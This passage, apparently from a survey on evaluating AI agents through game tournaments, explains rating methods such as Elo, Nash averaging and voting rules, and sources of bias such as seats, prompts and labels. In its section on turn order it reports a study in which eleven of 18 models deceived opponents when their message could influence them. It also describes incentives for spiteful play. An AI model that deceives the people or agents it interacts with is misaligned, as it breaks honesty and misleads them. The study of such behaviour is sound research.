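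A model can also be good at one side of a game and mediocre at the other. In The Resistance, five players choose teams for missions, and two of the players are secretly spies who want the missions to fail. GPT-5-mini had the highest rating of all models on the Resistance side, at 1296, but only 1076 as a spy, which put it in the middle of the ranking. Qwen2.5-3B did better as a spy, with a rating of 1050, than on the Resistance side, where it had the lowest rating, 603.

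GPT-5-mini's strength was choosing teams. Only 43% of the teams it proposed for the Resistance contained a spy, compared with 79% of randomly chosen teams. A single rating for the game would average this skill with its ordinary performance as a spy.

Across the six hidden-role games, a model's two ratings differed by more than 100 points in 37 of 60 cases. Some of these gaps come from the rules. In Chameleon, for example, even random players do better on the minority side. The Resistance is balanced under random play, so its gaps come from the models.

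### When opponents matter less

SocialGym's ratings changed little with the choice of opponents. He et al. recalculated each model's rating separately against the top three models, the middle four and the bottom three. The ratings moved by an average of 8 points, compared with an overall range of about 200. In 21 of 25 cases, actual win rates against stronger, similar or weaker opponents were also within 2 percentage points of those the ratings predicted.

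The gap between X's and Y's ratings could in principle shift by 376 points depending on their opponents, far more than any shift in SocialGym. On this scale, the difference between two agents' ratings is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their odds of winning. Against weak opponents, X's odds are 19 to 1 and Y's are 4 to 1, so X is about 271 points ahead. Against strong ones, X's odds are 2 to 3 and Y's are 11 to 9, so X is about 105 points behind.

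This is good evidence that general-purpose language models would rank in much the same order against a somewhat different set of similar opponents, when rated overall across many games. For several reasons, the finding may not apply more broadly.

The check combines 18 games, so a model that does unusually well against strong opponents in one game and badly in another can look steady overall. It also groups opponents by strength, so it would miss a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors, where each option beats one of the others but all three are equally strong overall. The pool contained no specialists and no opponents built to find a particular model's weakness, and such opponents could change a rating much more.

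The scoring method also affects how much a single opponent can change the result. A Bradley–Terry rating limits that influence because it counts a large win the same as a narrow one. Axelrod added up points, so one kingmaker could give tit-for-tat a lead of 287 points over its closest rival. Game Arena's poker scores count chips, so a single opponent can have too much influence on them as well.

He and colleagues designed their round robin around the opposite concern, that the models behind the other agents affect an interaction. They cite *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026), which studied a simulated social network where nobody wins or loses. Each simulated user had a persona, consisting of a biography and sample posts, and one of five language models wrote its posts and comments. Roytburg and Ippolito rotated the models among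 the personas to separate the effect of the model from that of the persona.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b attracted 1.42 times its proportional share of comments on average, while Mistral's Magistral-Small attracted fewer than chance would predict. A user's own model explained 10.2% of the variation in comments per post when the network had two models and 31.7% when it had four, while the persona's share fell from 8.6% to 5.6%.

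The choice of models, and not only their number, may have contributed to that rise. All 24 four-model runs used the same four models, including the most and the least popular, whereas most two-model runs did not include both.

Roytburg and Ippolito also found that, in two-model networks, including information about the other model raised the explained share from 10.2% to 27.8%. Extra information always raises this figure somewhat, but this increase is large. The other agents present can thus affect how much attention an agent gets, even if they barely affect which of two agents wins a game. A stable win rating is weak evidence that an agent will behave the same way among different counterparts. Placing the agent in a background population of strangers tests this more directly.

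### Why ranking rewards harming rivals

Round robins have another problem when the agents could gain by cooperating. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that ranking entrants rewards them for making their rivals do worse, even if they gain no points by doing so.

Suppose three entrants have 310, 300 and 250 points, and the one with 300 can give up 5 points to lower the leader's score by 100. It should decline if its goal is to score as many points as possible, but accept if its goal is to come first, because its 295 points would then be the highest score.

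SocialGym counts the player with the higher score as the winner, even in games where both could gain. In its bargaining game, two players repeatedly divide 10 tokens, and both get nothing from a round if the responder rejects the offer. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half and won 56% of its games, while GPT-4o accepted only 22% of such offers and won 76%. Each time GPT-4o rejected one, it lost tokens but its opponent lost more. GPT-4o may have done this out of spite or in the hope of a better offer later, but the scoring favoured it in either case.

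The prisoner's dilemma changes even more under this rule. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both count as a draw, and a program that always defects can never lose. Players no longer have any reason to cooperate, and tit-for-tat can at best draw every match.

Rewarding entrants in proportion to their points would remove the incentive to harm others, but Oesterheld considers it impractical. Organisers would be paying people just for entering, and charging a fee to prevent this might bring the contest under gambling law. A high rank also brings prestige, which organisers can't easily control.

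His remedy is to split the entrants at random into groups A and B. Every agent in A plays every agent in B, and no agent plays within its own group. The organisers then rank each group separately by the points its members earned. Agents don't compete for rank with their opponents, so they gain no advantage by lowering an opponent's score.

The split makes each agent's score depend more on which opponents it happened to draw, because with 40 entrants it faces 20 opponents instead of 39. Outsiders can also undo the separation by merging the two lists and calling the highest scorer the real winner, or by rerunning the published programs in an ordinary round robin. If that unofficial ranking brings prestige, entrants again have an incentive to harm others. Organisers could publish only the order within each group, but readers could not then see whether second place was close to first.

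How much a ranking encourages entrants to hurt each other depends on the game and the number of entrants. With only two entrants, a ranking turns any game into a zero-sum contest. With many, an entrant gains less by hurting a randomly chosen opponent, who is unlikely to be a close rival, unless only a few entrants have a real chance of winning and can recognise each other. Oesterheld suspects that spite has played little part in prisoner's dilemma tournaments, because the game offers no way to hurt an opponent at little loss to oneself, and expects more opportunities for spite in complex games.

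His proposal assumes that programs play each match separately. If agents remember earlier matches, an agent in group A might still gain by making a member of group B suspicious or hostile before that member plays the others in group A.

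## How match results become ratings

Axelrod added up points, while SocialGym and Game Arena's chess tournament converted results into ratings, which predict how often one agent beats another. Ratings replace hundreds of pairwise results with a short list and let organisers compare agents that have never played each other. But a single number per agent can't represent every pattern of results.

### Elo and Bradley–Terry

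The Elo system, which Arpad Elo designed for chess players, and the Bradley–Terry model rest on the same assumption. Each agent *i* has a strength *γᵢ* above zero, and its chance of beating agent *j* is its share of their combined strength:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}.$$

An agent three times as strong as its opponent therefore wins three games in four. The published rating is a logarithm of the strength, *R* = 400 log₁₀ *γ*, which turns the formula into

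$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}.$$

A lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

Elo adjusts the ratings after every match. Write *S* for the result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss) and *p̂* for the predicted chance of winning. The new rating is

$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + K\,(S - \hat{p}),$$

where *K* is usually 16 or 32. This rule follows from a standard way of penalising forecasts, −*S* log *p̂* − (1 − *S*) log(1 − *p̂*), which is large when the forecast gave a low probability to what happened. The slope of the penalty with respect to *Rᵢ* is *p̂* − *S*, apart from a constant, so the update is a small step in the direction that reduces the penalty.

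An agent rated 200 points below its opponent has a predicted 24% chance of winning. With *K* = 32, its rating rises by about 24 points after a win and falls by about 8 after a loss. If it does win 24% of such games, the gains and losses cancel out over time.

A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the results at once. Let *wᵢⱼ* be the number of times that agent *i* has beaten agent *j*. The fit chooses the strengths that make the observed results most probable, by maximising

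$$\log L = \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij}\, \log \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}.$$

Write *Wᵢ* for agent *i*'s wins against all opponents together and *Nᵢⱼ* for the number of matches between *i* and *j*. Setting the slope for each agent to zero then gives

$$W_i = \sum_{j} N_{ij}\, \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}.$$

The model fits each agent's strength so that its predicted number of wins equals the number it actually won. If two agents play 40 games and one wins 30, their strengths are in a ratio of 3 to 1, a gap of about 191 rating points. An agent that wins every match has no finite best-fitting strength, so organisers add a small correction to keep its rating finite.

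Elo suits human players, whose skill changes from month to month. A released language model usually stays the same, so for Game Arena, Plomecka and colleagues periodically refit the ratings to the whole set of results. The order of the matches then doesn't affect the ratings.

The last equation ensures only that the fit reproduces each agent's total number of wins. The fit can still be wrong about an agent's results against a particular opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues prove the equivalent result for Elo and point out that many different tables of results lead to identical ratings.

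### A cycle among Go programs

Balduzzi and colleagues tested Elo on published results for eight Go programs, seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival called Zen. Zen and two of the AlphaGo versions form a cycle, in which each program tends to beat one of the other two and lose to the other. One of these AlphaGo versions used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other used a policy network, which suggests moves.

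| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value-net AlphaGo against policy-net AlphaGo | 70% | 41% |
| Policy-net AlphaGo against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value-net AlphaGo | 60% | 42% |

The Elo ratings favoured the wrong agent in two of the three pairings. More games would not have helped, because ratings rank agents in a single order. When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, any three ratings must get at least one winner wrong.

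Balduzzi and colleagues convert each win rate *p* into log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), to separate what ratings can represent from what they can't. The log-odds are zero for an even match and change sign when the two agents swap places. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds for each pair equal the first agent's rating minus the second's. An agent's rating is the average of its log-odds over the whole field, with a zero for itself. The differences between ratings are the transitive part of the results, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

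A 100% win rate has infinite log-odds, so this example uses 90% for the policy network against Zen. With only the three Go programs included, the ratings are 0.15 for the value network, 0.45 for the policy network and −0.60 for Zen.

| Pairing | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value net against policy net | 0.85 | −0.30 | 1.15 |
| Policy net against Zen | 2.20 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
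| Zen against value net | 0.41 | −0.74 | 1.15 |

The ratings keep only the transitive part of the results, and in two rows this gives the higher rating to the agent that is more likely to lose. The cyclic part, which the ratings leave out, is larger than any difference between them. Ratings can reproduce a table of results exactly only if, for every three agents A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A add up to zero. Here they add up to about 3.45.

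It is less clear how often this matters for language models. SocialGym's ratings predicted most win rates well and barely changed with opponents' strength, though that check could have missed cycles. An organiser can test for cycles with little extra work by running this calculation on the pairwise results and reporting the size of the cyclic part.

### Copies of an agent or a task

Ratings also change when someone adds a clone, a copy or near copy of an agent already in the data. Balduzzi and colleagues show this with three agents in a balanced cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. All three have an average log-odds of zero. Adding a copy of C gives B two opponents that it nearly always beats and A two that it nearly always loses to. The averages become 1.15 for B, −1.15 for A and 0 for both C and its copy.

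B now looks like the best agent, although nobody has learned anything new about any of them. A Bradley–Terry fit to the same four agents, with equal numbers of matches, puts B about 180 points above A. It predicts that B would beat A 74% of the time, but A wins 99% of their games.

Adding copies of an agent can make ratings less accurate even when the results contain no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of each agent, the fitted ratings predict that A will beat C about 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction drops to about 63%, because the close matches against B far outnumber the one-sided matches between A and C.

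Developers often enter several versions of the same model, so near copies are common. Tasks can also be near copies of each other. In Chatbot Arena, a public website that compares language models, people type in prompts, two models answer, and the better answer wins. Anyone can submit the same kind of prompt many times, which will raise the rating of a model that is good at it.

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated what happens if developers try to maximise such a rating. Each simulated model had a level for each of several skills, and each prompt tested a mix of them. At every step, the simulation added a new model designed to get the highest rating. Under Elo, successive models specialised in whichever skills the starting prompts tested most. In a second version, each step also added the prompt, out of 64 candidates,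 that best separated the existing models. The range of skills then narrowed further.

The simulation explains how ratings could narrow models, since an average rewards improvement on whatever is most common in the test. It doesn't show that Chatbot Arena has narrowed real models, because the simulated developers cared only about the rating, while real developers also have customers and other benchmarks to consider.

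### Nash averaging, step by step

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which removes the effect of clones. It replaces the plain average over opponents with a weighted one and calculates the weights from the match results.

Consider three agents where A beats B 78% of the time, B beats C 78% of the time and C beats A 62% of the time. In log-odds, the results are:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Plain average |
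|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | −1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | −1.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

Nash averaging treats the table as a game between two people. Each chooses an agent without seeing the other's choice and scores the log-odds that the table gives for their agent against the other's. They may choose at random, with any probabilities. Nash averaging looks for a mix of agents that nobody can beat on average. If both people use that mix, neither can gain by changing theirs alone, which game theory calls a Nash equilibrium.

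Write *a*, *b* and *c* for the weights in that mix. In this example, every agent must score exactly zero against it:

- for A: 1.25*b* − 0.5*c* = 0
- for B: −1.25*a* + 1.25*c* = 0
- for C: 0.5*a* − 1.25*b* = 0

The weights must also add up to 1, so the solution is 5/12 for A, 2/12 for B and 5/12 for C. An agent's Nash average is its average log-odds against this mix. All three agents score zero, so they tie, whereas the plain average put A first.

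If a second copy of C enters, the two copies share C's weight of 5/12, with 5/24 each, and all the Nash averages stay at zero. The plain averages change to 0.31 for B, 0.06 for A and −0.19 for C, which moves B ahead of A. The two copies could also divide the 5/12 unevenly, so to get a unique answer, the method chooses the equilibrium with maximum entropy, which spreads the weight most evenly.

Under Nash averaging, an agent that beats all the others gets all the weight, so the method rates every agent by its results against that one. The ratings therefore reflect performance against the hardest mix of opponents, which may not be what matters to an evaluator who wants to know how an agent will do among ordinary counterparts.

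A more practical objection is that a tiny change in the data can change the ratings greatly. If C's win rate against A falls from 62% to just above 50%, all three agents are still tied. If it falls to just below 50%, A beats everyone and gets all the weight, and B's rating drops from 0 to −1.25, even though B's own results haven't changed. No realistic number of games can distinguish a win rate of 50.1% from one of 49.9%. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the weights can jump like this.

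### When the opponents are tasks

Nash averaging also works on ordinary benchmarks. It sets up a game in which one player picks agents and the other picks the tasks on which those agents do worst. The game's equilibrium gives weights to the agents and the tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this method to 20 agents on 54 Atari video games. Human players tied with the best programs, and the researchers concluded that programs had not yet surpassed humans on the suite as a whole.

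That tie is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all agents that receive weight in an equilibrium have the same score. If one scored lower, the player would drop it. So once the human received any weight, the human score had to equal those of the best programs.

Lanctot and colleagues found that Nash averaging, applied to eight agents on 54 Atari games, gave weight to only four of the games. When they added human scores and an agent that moved at random, the method again gave weight to four games, but only Breakout was in both sets.

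AgentBench has eight tasks, but the method used only two of them. It gave 86.5% of the weight to web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first, and GPT-4 then tied with GPT-3.5-turbo. Although these models are old, the behaviour comes from the method.

Ignoring repeated tasks can also be a mistake. A company whose agents spend most of their time on refunds may deliberately fill most of its test with refund requests. A method that counts repeats as a single task discards this intended weighting. Lanctot and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators should be able to decide how much each task counts, and reject the requirement that copies of a task should not affect the ratings.

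Whether copies should count toward a rating can depend on why they are there. If developers entered ten versions of one model to promote it, nine of them should not affect the rating. But if a type of task appears ten times because users meet it ten times as often, all ten should probably count.

### Multidimensional Elo and alpha-Rank

Balduzzi and colleagues also describe a rating that can represent cycles. The simplest version of multidimensional Elo gives each agent a rating *r* and two further numbers, *x* and *y*. It predicts the log-odds of *i* beating *j* as

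$$r_i - r_j + x_i y_j - y_i x_j.$$

The values *x* and *y* can be pictured as a position on a map. Seen from the centre, the extra term favours *i* when *j* is less than half a turn anticlockwise from *i*. If rock, scissors and paper are spaced evenly around a circle in that order, going anticlockwise, each beats the next.

For the three Go programs, this model predicted win rates of 72%, 98% and 55%, close to the actual 70%, 100% and 60%. Some improvement is unsurprising, since the model uses three numbers per program to describe just 28 pairings among eight programs. Predicting pairings left out of the fit would be a harder test.

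Multidimensional Elo corrects the predictions, but it doesn't produce a ranking that takes cycles into account. Looking only at *r* still reduces each agent to a single strength. Lanctot and colleagues also note that adding copies of agents can still distort the fit.

Alpha-Rank handles cycles by modelling a process that keeps moving from one agent to another, generally towards agents that do better against the current one. An agent's rating is the share of time the process spends on it in the long run. In a balanced three-way cycle, each agent's rating is one third. The method also works for games with more than two players and for games where both sides can gain.

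The long-run shares depend on the assumed process and don't predict who would win a particular match. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Deviation Ratings* as the first to ignore clones in games of this general kind, which implies that alpha-Rank does not.

### Treating each task as a voter

Scores from different tasks are also hard to combine because their ranges differ. In the Atari data, one skiing game has scores below −10,000, far outside the range of the other games. With raw scores, Nash averaging would put all its weight on skiing. Evaluators therefore rescale the scores first, and the choice of scale affects the result.

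Lanctot and colleagues avoid rescaling by treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst. A voting rule then combines the rankings. For matches between agents, each game counts as a vote, and a seven-player game is a vote that ranks seven agents. Three properties matter for the choice of rule:

- Condorcet consistency: an agent that beats every other agent on a majority of tasks comes first.
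- Clone consistency: adding near copies of an agent does not change the result.
- Population consistency: if two separate sets of tasks have the same winner, that agent also wins when they are combined.

| Voting rule | Condorcet | Clone | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda (points for each place) | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland (pairwise wins) | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes | No |
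| Schulze | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No rule that always names a definite winner can have both the Condorcet and the population property. Maximal lotteries have both because they return probabilities instead. The calculation resembles Nash averaging, except that each entry in the table is the number of tasks on which one agent beats the other, minus the number on which it loses. To rank all the agents, Lanctot and colleagues find the winner or winners, remove them and repeat the calculation with the rest. Agents that form a cycle are removed in the same round.

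An evaluator can count a task twice by giving it two votes. The method also keeps every task in the evaluation. When the researchers added the human and random players to the Atari data, the order of the original eight agents hardly changed.

Votes don't record the size of each difference, though. A task on which one agent scores 99% and another 98% counts the same as one on which they score 99% and 2%. In a safety test, or in a poker game where one loss leaves a player with nothing, the size of the difference may be the most important result.

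Lanctot and colleagues also tested whether voting could predict results, using 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and betrayal. In each of 50 random splits, they ranked the players using all but 3,000 games, then used the rankings to predict the order of finish in those 3,000. Copeland's rule and two versions of approval voting, which gives a vote to each of the top two or three players, made significantly smaller errors than Elo, but Borda did significantly worse. The maximal lottery that the paper recommends would be hard to calculate here because the table comparing each pair of the 52,958 players has about 2.8 billion entries.

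### More than two players

Nash averaging works best when one side's gain is the other's loss. All equilibria then have the same value, and evaluators can compute one efficiently. With three players, or when both sides can gain, there may be many equilibria with different values, so evaluators need a rule for choosing between them. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, and an agent that has learned to keep left would do well in one and badly in the other.

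Marris and colleagues use a broader idea called a coarse correlated equilibrium. Picture a coordinator who draws a complete line-up at random, with one choice for each player. Each player can follow the draw or commit to a fixed choice beforehand. The coordinator's plan is an equilibrium if no player expects to gain by committing. The deviation rating of a choice *a′* is the amount its player would gain:

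$$r(a') = \sum_{a} \sigma(a)\,\big[\,G(a', a_{-}) - G(a)\,\big].$$

Here *σ*(*a*) is the probability of line-up *a*, *G* is the player's payoff and *a*₋ stands for the other players' choices. Higher ratings are better. At an equilibrium, no player gains by committing to a single choice, so no rating is above zero. Even the best choice has a negative rating if committing to any choice would lower the player's expected payoff.

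Many plans may qualify, so the method chooses the one with the smallest maximum gain from committing. It fixes the ratings of the choices that reach this maximum, then repeats the step for the others. A copied choice only repeats an existing condition, so the ratings do not change.

Marris and colleagues applied deviation ratings to LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, using a three-player game. Two players each choose a model and the third chooses a task. Each model player's score is its model's result on that task minus the other model's, and the task player's score is the size of the difference. Plain averages and Elo ranked the models in almost the same order. Under deviation ratings, four models from 2024 tied for first place: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. Each was particularly strong on a different task.

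A tie like this is reasonable if readers have no view on which tasks matter. It is less useful to someone choosing a model for a known job. The result also depends on the task player's payoff, which the researchers designed to favour tasks that separate the models. A payoff that favoured the hardest tasks would produce different weights.

Liu and colleagues choose equilibria differently. One of their methods starts with players who choose almost at random and gradually makes them more responsive to payoffs, which normally leads to a single equilibrium. But copies of an option affect a random choice. With one copy of A and nine of B, it picks B 90% of the time. They therefore replace the usual measure of randomness with one that counts copies together.

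Their evaluation game also has three players, but it is deliberately asymmetric. One player, the "king", tries to pick the best model, and a "rebel" gets the worst possible score if it picks the same model. Both papers give sensible reasons for their choices, and both methods are unaffected by clones. But no equilibrium is neutral, so an evaluator who uses either method should explain why that game and that equilibrium suit the question.

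### How a working arena rates its models

Three of the researchers behind these methods, Marc Lanctot, Siqi Liu and Ian Gemp, also work on Game Arena, but its combined leaderboard uses Bradley–Terry. By November 2026, the leaderboard covered 39 models and ten games, with 147,015 episodes.

A full round robin would have been expensive, so Plomecka and colleagues use an adaptive scheduler. In most games, each pair of models starts with a target of 20 episodes in each seating order. About every four minutes, the scheduler fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results of each game and estimates its confidence that the stronger-looking model in a pair really is stronger:

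$$q = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|d|}{\sqrt{V}}\right).$$

Here *d* is the estimated gap in strength, *V* is the variance of that estimate and *Φ* turns the ratio into a value between 0.5 and 1. The pair keeps its full target up to a confidence of 0.95. Above that, the target shrinks, to 78% at 0.98 and 49% at 0.99. It grows again if later results reduce the confidence.

The scheduler therefore concentrates episodes on closely rated pairs. Pairs within 40 rating points of each other used 95.6% of their maximum number of episodes, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5%. The arena played 61.7% fewer episodes than a uniform schedule would have needed, at a cost of about $1.4 million instead of $3.8 million. Poker accounted for nearly three quarters of the spending.

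Part of the reported saving comes from a mistake in two of the games. In Word Association and the Coin Game, two copies of one model play as a team against two copies of another. The scheduler compared every player on one team with every player on the other, so it recorded each episode as four identical results. These duplicate results create the clone problem again.

Counting every result four times makes an estimate look twice as precise as it is. If the rating gap between two agents is 1.3 times its standard error, the confidence should be about 0.90, and the pair should keep its full target of 20 episodes in each order. The overcounting raises the ratio to 2.6 and the confidence to 0.995, which cuts the target to five.

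Plomecka and colleagues report the error and estimate its effect. The other eight games saved 61.9%, and the total saving would still be 53.3% if the two team games had saved nothing, so the overall conclusion hardly depends on the team games. The researchers project a total saving of 58.9% with a corrected scheduler. In simulations, the correction also reduced the share of confidently ordered pairs that were in the wrong order, from 1.68% to 0.26% in Word Association and from 0.43% to 0.03% in the Coin Game. The final leaderboard counts each episode only once, so the fourfold counting does not directly affect the ratings.

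The best test of the scheduler used records from an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models played a complete round robin of 6,120 games. Plomecka and colleagues ran the scheduler on these records 200 times, drawing the games in a different order each time. It needed 1,462 games on average and always found the same top five models as the full tournament. A uniform schedule with the same number of games found them 54.5% of the time.

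However, the scheduler was no better at estimating the size of the rating gaps, and it often ranked the top two models in the wrong order, though they were only 7 points apart in the full tournament. The test also covered only one game.

Choosing which matches to play next is called active evaluation. Plomecka and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison of such methods by Lanctot and others, which measures how far each method's ranking is from a known true ranking. Elo was a reliable baseline in that comparison, though a voting-based method did better on real Atari data. Despite the flaws described above, Elo evidently recovers a good order in many practical cases.

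### What a single strength leaves out

To combine the ten games, Plomecka and colleagues weight each result by 1 divided by the number of results in that game. Otherwise poker, with 29,932 episodes, would count more than three times as much as chess, with 8,838. They then use one Bradley–Terry fit to get a single strength estimate for each model.

Giving each game equal weight is also a choice, and here it gives half the total weight to similar tests. Five of the ten games are board games in which both players see everything, and experts rated all five as demanding a great deal of planning and very little reasoning about other players' minds. When the researchers gave equal weight to categories of games instead, 30 of the 741 pairs of models changed order, and the same five models remained at the top. The similarity among the board games appears to have a modest effect here, but a suite with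 more of them would shift the ratings further.

A single strength can hide large differences between models. In the arena's first release, Claude Opus 5 had a combined rating of 247 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243. Their direct matches look nothing like an even contest:

| Game | Claude Opus 5 won | Drawn | GPT-5.6 Sol won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four board games other than chess | 54 | 1 | 13 |
| Chess | 0 | 0 | 8 |
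| Poker | 82 | 0 | 118 |
| Bargaining | 2 | 12 | 8 |

Someone who needs an agent to negotiate would learn more from the bargaining row than from the combined rating, although 22 games is a small sample. Game Arena also publishes ratings for each game, which partly solves the problem. But those ratings still give each agent only one number per game, so they cannot show a cycle in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

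The combined rating in Game Arena also depends on whether a model is scheduled against close rivals or much weaker opponents. The schedule would make no difference on average if a single strength described each model perfectly, but a model's lead over an opponent changes from game to game. The average gap between two models is 235 points within a single game but only 92 points on the combined scale.

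Plomecka and colleagues discovered the effect when they simulated removing each model and re-entering it. The simulated scheduler stopped scheduling one-sided pairings sooner than the live one had, so the returning model played more of its games against close rivals. The three top models ended up 61 to 71 points below their published ratings. Replacing the simulated results with their expected values moved the final ratings by at most 2.5 points, so chance did not cause the drop.

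The published 95% intervals for those three models are only about 14 to 15 points wide. They measure how much the ratings would vary if the arena collected similar results again with the same schedule. They exclude the error from giving each model a single strength across ten different games, which can be several times larger for the top models.

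## Seats, prompts, harnesses and chance

The same two agents can get a different result if they swap seats, read a slightly different prompt or play again. Evaluators can control for each of these factors, but only partly.

### Moving first and holding the better cards

In the card game UNO, the player who starts has an advantage. *LLMs as Agentic Cooperative Players in Multiplayer UNO* (2025) measured it in runs of 10,000 games with random programs and with rule-based ones, then reported the language models' results by seat.

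The effect of a seat depends on the model, so subtracting the programs' advantage from a model's score wouldn't work. *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (2025) compares win rates for moving first and moving second. For most models the two rates were within about 5 percentage points of each other, but when moving first, Gemini-2-Flash's win rate was 13.2 points higher and ChatGPT-4o's was 21.7 points lower.

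The usual control is to play each game twice with the seats swapped and the same random seed, so that the cards or dice come out the same. Suppose agent A is better than B by *d* points per game, and the first seat with its cards is worth *L* points. A's average margin over the two games is

$$\frac{(d + L + e_1) + (d - L + e_2)}{2} = d + \frac{e_1 + e_2}{2}.$$

The value of the seat cancels out, but the other sources of luck, *e*₁ and *e*₂, remain. The seed fixes the cards but not the text that the models generate. Game Arena, for example, mirrors its poker hands, which Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues say reduces luck significantly without eliminating it.

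Averaging an agent's results across the two seats also hides any difference between them, such as the role gaps in SocialGym. Someone who will use the agent only as a buyer needs its score as a buyer.

Werewolf has eight seats, so Game Arena rotates who speaks and votes first. The organisers' tests can't show whether this matters. The village's win rate fell from 60.6% to 56.7% when they introduced rotation, but at the same time they stopped the Doctor from protecting the same player twice in a row. Each figure also has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the drop could be due to chance.

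Turn order can affect how agents behave as well as who wins. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), the average price was lower when the buyer made the first offer. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) tested 18 models that sent the other player a message and also chose an action. Eleven were significantly more likely to act against their own message if they sent it before the other player chose. With 18 tests, chance alone would produce about one such result. A false message can't influence a player who has already chosen, so a test in which the other player always chose first would make these eleven models look more honest than they are.

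### One sentence in the prompt

In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), groups of 16 agents searched a grid for high payoffs and learned from their neighbours in a network. When they weren't told where to start, the agents picked the exact centre in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves. Telling them to start at random raised the average payoff by 9.44 points, a larger effect than the choice among eight network layouts had.

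The instruction also changed whether the network's layout appeared to affect payoffs. Under the original prompt, the average distance between agents in the network had no detectable effect (slope −0.41, *p* = 0.62). With random starts, longer distances lowered payoffs (slope −1.37, *p* = 0.003).

Giving every agent the same prompt makes a comparison fairer, but the wording may still suit one model better than another. Testing several wordings and reporting the range of results is more informative, though no set of wordings is complete.

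Labels are easier to control. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) swapped the order of two actions called A and B and found that the models' bias followed the letter, not the position. If A always means "cooperate", a bias towards A will look like cooperation. Shuffling the labels between episodes averages out this bias, but not the effects of the rest of the prompt.

### Telling a model who it is playing

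Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested what happens when the prompt tells a model that it is playing against itself. They used a public goods game with 20 rounds. In each round, both players receive 10 points and decide how many to put into a shared pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally, so a player who contributes *C* when the total is *T* earns

$$10 - C + \frac{1.6\,T}{2}.$$

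Each point contributed returns 0.8 points to the contributor, so each player earns most by contributing nothing. But if both contribute everything, they get 16 points each, compared with 10 if neither contributes.

GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The prompt either described the opponent as another AI agent or falsely identified it by the model's own name. It also told each model to prioritise the common good, told it to prioritise its own payoff, or gave neither instruction. Each combination ran for 100 games.

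The table shows how much average contributions changed when the prompt used the model's own name, for three of the nine combinations of instructions:

| Instructions | Model | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common good for both | GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 |
| Own payoff for both | GPT-4o | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Own payoff for GPT-4o, neither for Claude | GPT-4o | +2.15 | −0.45 |
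| | Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.25 | −0.28 |

For the second study, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name every round, and no longer asked for reasons. Most of the effects in the table shrank a great deal and two changed direction, so Long and Teplica seem too generous in describing the differences as slightly less pronounced. Because they made all three changes at once, we can't tell which one was responsible.

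In a third study, four real copies of the same model played together. When told to prioritise the common good, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to nearly 2.5 points more if the other players were labelled with its own name, whereas in the first study it had contributed less. The label can clearly matter, but these experiments don't show that models generally cooperate more with themselves. They also had no condition that named a different model, so part of the effect may come from seeing any specific name.

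*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) makes a cleaner comparison, between two prompts that are identical except that one describes the opponents as humans and the other as AI models. Players guess a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others guess 50 on average, the best guess is about 33. If they have worked that out too and guess 33, the best guess is about 22, and so on towards zero. The label is therefore useful information, because a model that expects AI opponents to reason further than people should guess lower against them.

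Evaluators therefore shouldn't treat every effect of a label as an error. A sensible default is to give agents the information they would have in real use. Neutral names remove the explicit label, but a model might still recognise another's style. The self-recognition studies that Long and Teplica cite have mixed results on how well models identify their own text.

### Invalid moves and extra reasoning

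*LLM CHESS* (2025) reports results for 44 models against an opponent that moved at random. Failures to follow instructions ended 71.9% of games for models without built-in reasoning and 24.4% for reasoning models. For many of these models, the result depended more on producing usable replies than on choosing good moves.

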